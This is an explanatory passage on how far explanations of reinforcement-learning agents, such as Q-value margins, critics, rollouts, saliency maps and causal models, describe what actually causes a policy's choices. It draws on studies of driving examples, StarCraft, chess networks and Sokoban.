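Language-model agents that write code show a similar pattern. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested three models on three kinds of programming task. Confidence scores calculated from the models' output probabilities had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.70. Classifiers that read the models' internal states as the models chose their actions had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and did better than the output probabilities in all nine combinations of model and task. The internal states therefore contained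 information about likely failure that the probabilities lacked. These scores apply to whole attempts, so they can't identify which of an agent's confident decisions was the mistake.

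## How far these explanations are causal accounts of a policy

A passenger who asks why the car kept its lane is asking for a cause. Whether "moving left scored 0.2 less" gives her one depends on exactly what she wants explained and on how the car turns its scores into actions.

### Three questions and the tests they need

The usual way to test whether one thing causes another is to change the first, hold everything else fixed and see whether the second changes. With a driving agent, engineers can change three different things, and each change answers a different question:

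| Question | What to change | Test on the car |
|---|---|---|
| What would the other action have led to? | The action | Make the car move left and record what follows |
| Which features of the situation led to the choice? | The input | Take the lorry off the road and see whether the car still keeps its lane |
| Which internal computation led to the choice? | The network's activations, the numbers its layers pass on while it processes an input | Alter some of those numbers and see whether the car still keeps its lane |

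The answers can differ. Suppose a yellow sign always stood before a closed left lane on the training roads, and the network learned to lower its estimate for moving left by 0.3 whenever a yellow sign is in view. The car now passes a yellow sign that advertises a hotel, scores keeping its lane at 10.0 and moving left at 9.8, and keeps its lane. If engineers force it left in many simulated runs, the move earns 10.1 on average, so the car chose wrongly. If they delete the sign from the simulated road, the estimate for moving left rises to 10.1 and the car moves left. To learn how the sign had this effect, they would have to find the activations that respond to yellow signs and switch them off.

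The margin alone is not enough to answer any of these questions. It is a forecast of how much worse the other action would be, and here the forecast is wrong. A rollout would answer the question about consequences and expose the error, but nothing in the video would point to the sign. Reward decomposition might give a clue by showing that moving left was predicted to be slow, but the bars would look the same if a real lane closure had caused the low estimate. A search like STACHE's, which changes the input, would find the sign only if the user had listed signs among the variables.

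Saulières describes a framework by Dazeley and colleagues that, in simplified form, sorts explanations into two types. "Perception" covers how the agent's perceptions affect its actions, and "action" covers how its choice affects the outcome. The first roughly matches changing the input, and the second changing the action. The simplified framework has no separate type for the network's internal computation.

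Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the usual input-based definition of a counterfactual explanation doesn't carry over directly from classifiers to agents, because agents also have goals and plans. For example, a car about to leave the motorway may keep its lane in traffic where a car staying on it would move left. Someone who varied only the traffic wouldn't discover that the car kept its lane because of the exit.

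### Scores that produce the choice and scores that describe it

The greedy car's scores are a cause of its choice. If an engineer adds 0.3 to the score for moving left just before the car compares its options, that score becomes 10.1 and the car moves left.

The same test works on a decomposed value if the agent calculates its totals from the parts, as the agents of Juozapaitis and colleagues do. Raising the speed part of the value of moving left from 14.0 to 14.3 makes the car move left. But if engineers trained a separate network afterwards to supply the parts, changing those numbers would not affect how the car drives.

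The scores are only the immediate cause of the action, though. Every greedy agent compares its scores as the last step before acting, so changing them can change the action, but they don't explain why the agent scored the actions as it did. The test with the added 0.3 has the same result whether a lorry or a hotel sign lowered the score for moving left.

In an actor-critic agent such as PPO, only the actor picks the action, so the critic's values aren't even a shallow cause of it. After training, an engineer could add 300 to the critic's estimate or delete the critic, and the car would drive exactly as before. The critic did help shape the actor during training, but testing that influence would mean changing the critic and training the car again. If the two networks share their early layers, the critic's values can also correlate with the actor's choices because both depend on the same features.

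A network's policy and value outputs can disagree about which move is better. In the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, the policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head predicts the result of the game. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied 8,648 chess puzzles in which the network's intermediate layers favoured the winning move but its final output favoured another. They compared the value head's predictions for the positions after the two moves. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value head predicted a better result for the player after the winning move, so its predictions could not have justified the network's choice.

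The researchers selected puzzles that the policy head got wrong, so this figure doesn't measure how often the two outputs disagree in general. Leela's policy head learns to imitate the results of a search through possible continuations, so Leela is not a standard actor-critic agent. But like an actor, the policy head produces its probabilities without using the value head's prediction.

In normal play, the full engine searches through continuations, guided by the policy head's probabilities and the value head's predictions, and plays the move the search visited most often. Changing the predictions could then change the move. Whether the network's outputs help cause the choice or only describe it therefore depends on the program, even when the network is the same.

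### What a rollout takes for granted

A rollout changes the action, so it is the right kind of test for what the alternative would have led to. Its result still depends on the simulator, and more runs in the same simulator would not reveal where it differs from reality. Suppose the simulated drivers always make room, and moving left earns 9.8. If one real driver in twenty closes the gap, and this lowers the car's score by 10 points, the true average is 9.3.

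The result also depends on how the car drives after the forced action. If it has rarely used the left lane, it may drive badly there, and moving left will look worse than it would with more practice. Another week of training could improve the outcome on the same road.

The passenger may want to know what would have happened on that particular afternoon if the car had moved left. A rollout with newly drawn random events estimates what moving left does on average. To replay that afternoon, the simulator has to reuse the same random events and, if the agent has a memory, restore its contents from that moment. This is impossible on a real road, because nobody can make the other drivers repeat the same conditions and choices.

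Even a perfect rollout would not explain the choice of lane, because the two videos would be the same if the car had picked its lane by tossing a coin and then driven normally.

Without a simulator, engineers can learn an approximate model of what actions do. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, use a structural causal model, a graph of variables with an equation for how each one depends on those before it. They add actions to the graph's arrows and call the result an action influence model. Their main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with nine variables and four actions. When the agent trains soldiers, for instance, the number of soldiers depends on the numbers of supply depots and barracks. When it attacks, the number of enemy units it destroys depends on how many soldiers it has. The method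 estimates the equations during training from the agent's recorded experience.

To explain why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks, the method follows the arrows from each action to the rewards and compares the two chains. It also calculates when barracks would have been the better choice, which in this example was with three supply depots rather than the one the agent had. The resulting explanation is that the agent built the supply depot to have more of them, with the eventual goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

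Someone has to draw the graph first, because the method can estimate how strong an arrow is but can't add a missing one. If the car's designers forgot that moving left can make the driver behind brake, that reason for staying in the lane would never appear in an explanation. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but argue that specifying the directions of the arrows is much easier than learning a full model of the environment, and that the data can be used to check them.

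The graph is also a model of the game, so it describes what actions do, not how the agent chooses them. The StarCraft agent in the computational tests used A2C, an actor-critic method. It did not use the graph, and would have built the same supply depots even if every arrow had been wrong. Using "wanted" in the explanation therefore assumes that the agent acts as if it were pursuing the goals in the graph.

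### Testing which features mattered

To identify the features that influence a policy, researchers often use saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an image. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined the claims people base on these maps. Across 90 papers, they found 46 such claims about agents, all in 11 of the papers. Only three of the claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

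Many saliency methods change the input, for example by blurring or masking a small region. But this can produce images that would never appear in the game, and the network's response to them may be a poor guide to its behavior in normal play. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game and used the image rendered from that new state. They tested three claims using agents trained with A2C.

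One claim was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents famously learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks, and a saliency map seemed to confirm that the agent was aiming at one. If it was, the tunnel should have stayed equally salient when the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways. Instead, it became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. The researchers measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the result weakens the evidence for the claim more than the claim itself.

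In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Resetting the score at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it or making it count down harmed the agent's results to different degrees, while the saliency map stayed much the same. The map correctly showed that the score influenced the agent, but not which changes to the score would do harm.

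The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach. The researchers moved the enemies nearer and further away, and found no significant effect for any of the five. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by changing the game.

"The car didn't move left because of the lorry" is a hypothesis of this kind. An engineer can test it by removing the lorry from the simulated road and recording the scores again, which is more reliable than painting over it in the camera image. But removing the lorry may change too much, because the traffic behind it would also speed up. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. To test whether the car reacts to the lorry's size, the engineer would do better to replace the lorry with a small car at the same distance and speed.

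### Whether the network considered the alternative

A ranking that puts moving left second is not evidence that the car considered moving left and decided against it, though a passenger who hears the ranking will probably imagine that it did. A DQN scores every action in one pass, including actions that nobody would seriously consider. In a table of Q-values, the 9.8 for moving left is a stored number, and looking it up involves no thought about the left lane.

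A more definite meaning of "considered" could be that the network represents what would happen after the alternative action and that this representation affects the action's score. Researchers can test for this by changing the network's activations, and have done so in networks that play chess and Sokoban.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network without the engine's search. They used activation patching, which means running a network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from a slightly different input. Leela's network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so they could replace the activations for one square at a time. They did this in about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves.

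The square the player would move to on the following turn, after the opponent's reply, had a surprisingly large effect. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding squares directly involved with the first move or the altered piece, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. The network's choice therefore depends partly on a representation of its own later move. But Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several.

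*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) ran a version of this test on alternatives, using 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the alternative's first move made the network more likely to choose the main move, and disrupting the square of the alternative's follow-up move often had the same effect. This is the most direct evidence that a network can represent what comes after an alternative move, and that the alternative's probability depends on it.

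Cruz's experiments are weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score of one move makes the others more likely. Cruz also found that an attention head (a component that passes information between squares) seemed to carry information from the later move to the first move separately for each line. The network may assess each move by itself, with the scores affecting each other only at the output. And since Cruz selected near ties, the results don't show whether the network treats a runner-up with a probability of 2% the same way. Cruz adds that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

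In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that has no built-in model of the game. They trained simple classifiers to read its future movements from its activations, square by square. Together, the readings traced out routes for the agent and the boxes. The researchers then added activation patterns that stood for a different route, in levels with a short route and a longer one:

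| | Agent takes the longer route | Box takes the longer route |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns from the trained classifiers | 90% to 99% | 56% to 81% |
| Random patterns | 28% to 34% | 4% to 32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The agent takes the short route when its stored plan is left unchanged, so the plan is clearly a cause of its behaviour, and a deeper one than a final score. But the researchers put the longer route into the plan themselves, so their success doesn't show that the agent had already considered it. The evidence for that comes from individual examples, in which the decoded plan begins with a tempting route and then switches to a longer one that works.

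*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a switch can happen in a Sokoban network. The network stores planned pushes in separate channels for different directions and extends the plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goal. At an obstacle, it stores negative values. These spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route emerge.

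If the car worked like this, the actual alternative would be a route that it dropped partway through its computation. That route might not begin with the runner-up action. It could begin with the same action as the chosen route, for example if both start by keeping the lane and differ only at the next junction. An explanation that named the runner-up would then miss the actual alternative.

A network can also work out a move in some detail and still give it a low final probability. In one puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues studied, the winning move would have led to checkmate on the next turn, but its final probability was only 5.8%. When they cut a single connection that carried information about the follow-up move, the probability fell to 1.0%. The network had evidently looked ahead along the winning line, and this raised the move's final probability, though not by much.

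The researchers suspected that a general preference for safe moves, which grows in the late layers, had overridden the winning line. To test this, they changed the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. This is strong evidence that the preference affects the choice, but it doesn't prove that the change only restored answers the network had already found. In a more general set of puzzles, the same change let the network solve 62.4% of those it had solved in an intermediate layer and then lost, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved.

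### Predicting an agent without knowing its mechanism

Most passengers don't need to know any of this. An explanation of a car may be useful to them if it helps them predict what the car will do, just as a timetable helps people catch trains without describing their engines.

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations by this standard. They divided 120 people into four groups, who watched clips of the StarCraft agent. Except in the group without explanations, participants received answers to questions about why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so the maximum was 16. The average scores were:

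| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Causal model | 10.90 |
| Causal model with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the list of variables (p = 0.034), but the more detailed ones were not. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching. None of the explanations significantly affected trust.

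The graph played no part in the agent's decisions, so this result supports the view that an explanation can be useful without describing how the agent chooses. It is unclear what the participants learned. The graph may have taught them how StarCraft works, for example that more soldiers require more supply depots, which could have helped them predict what any sensible player would do.

A causal model's predictive accuracy also varies between agents. Madumal and colleagues had a program predict actions from the learned equations alone. It was right about 95% of the time for the StarCraft agent, but only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous actions the method can't handle accurately. Engineers could run a similar check on an actor-critic car before showing passengers the critic's values, by measuring how often the actor takes the action with the best estimated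 outcome.

Even if an explanation scores well on such a check, predictions that work on ordinary roads can fail where the mechanism matters. "The car moves left when the left lane is faster" might be correct for months, then fail when the car passes a yellow hotel sign. Engineers also need to know the mechanism to repair the car. Without it, they could spend a long time adjusting a critic that is already right when the fault is in the actor.

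The second problem is that the failures are probably more common among the decisions people ask about. If the critic and the actor agree 95% of the time, a passenger can use the critic's values to predict most of what the car does. But she will tend to ask for an explanation when the car surprises her, and those decisions may well include many of the 5% in which the critic's values favour a different action.
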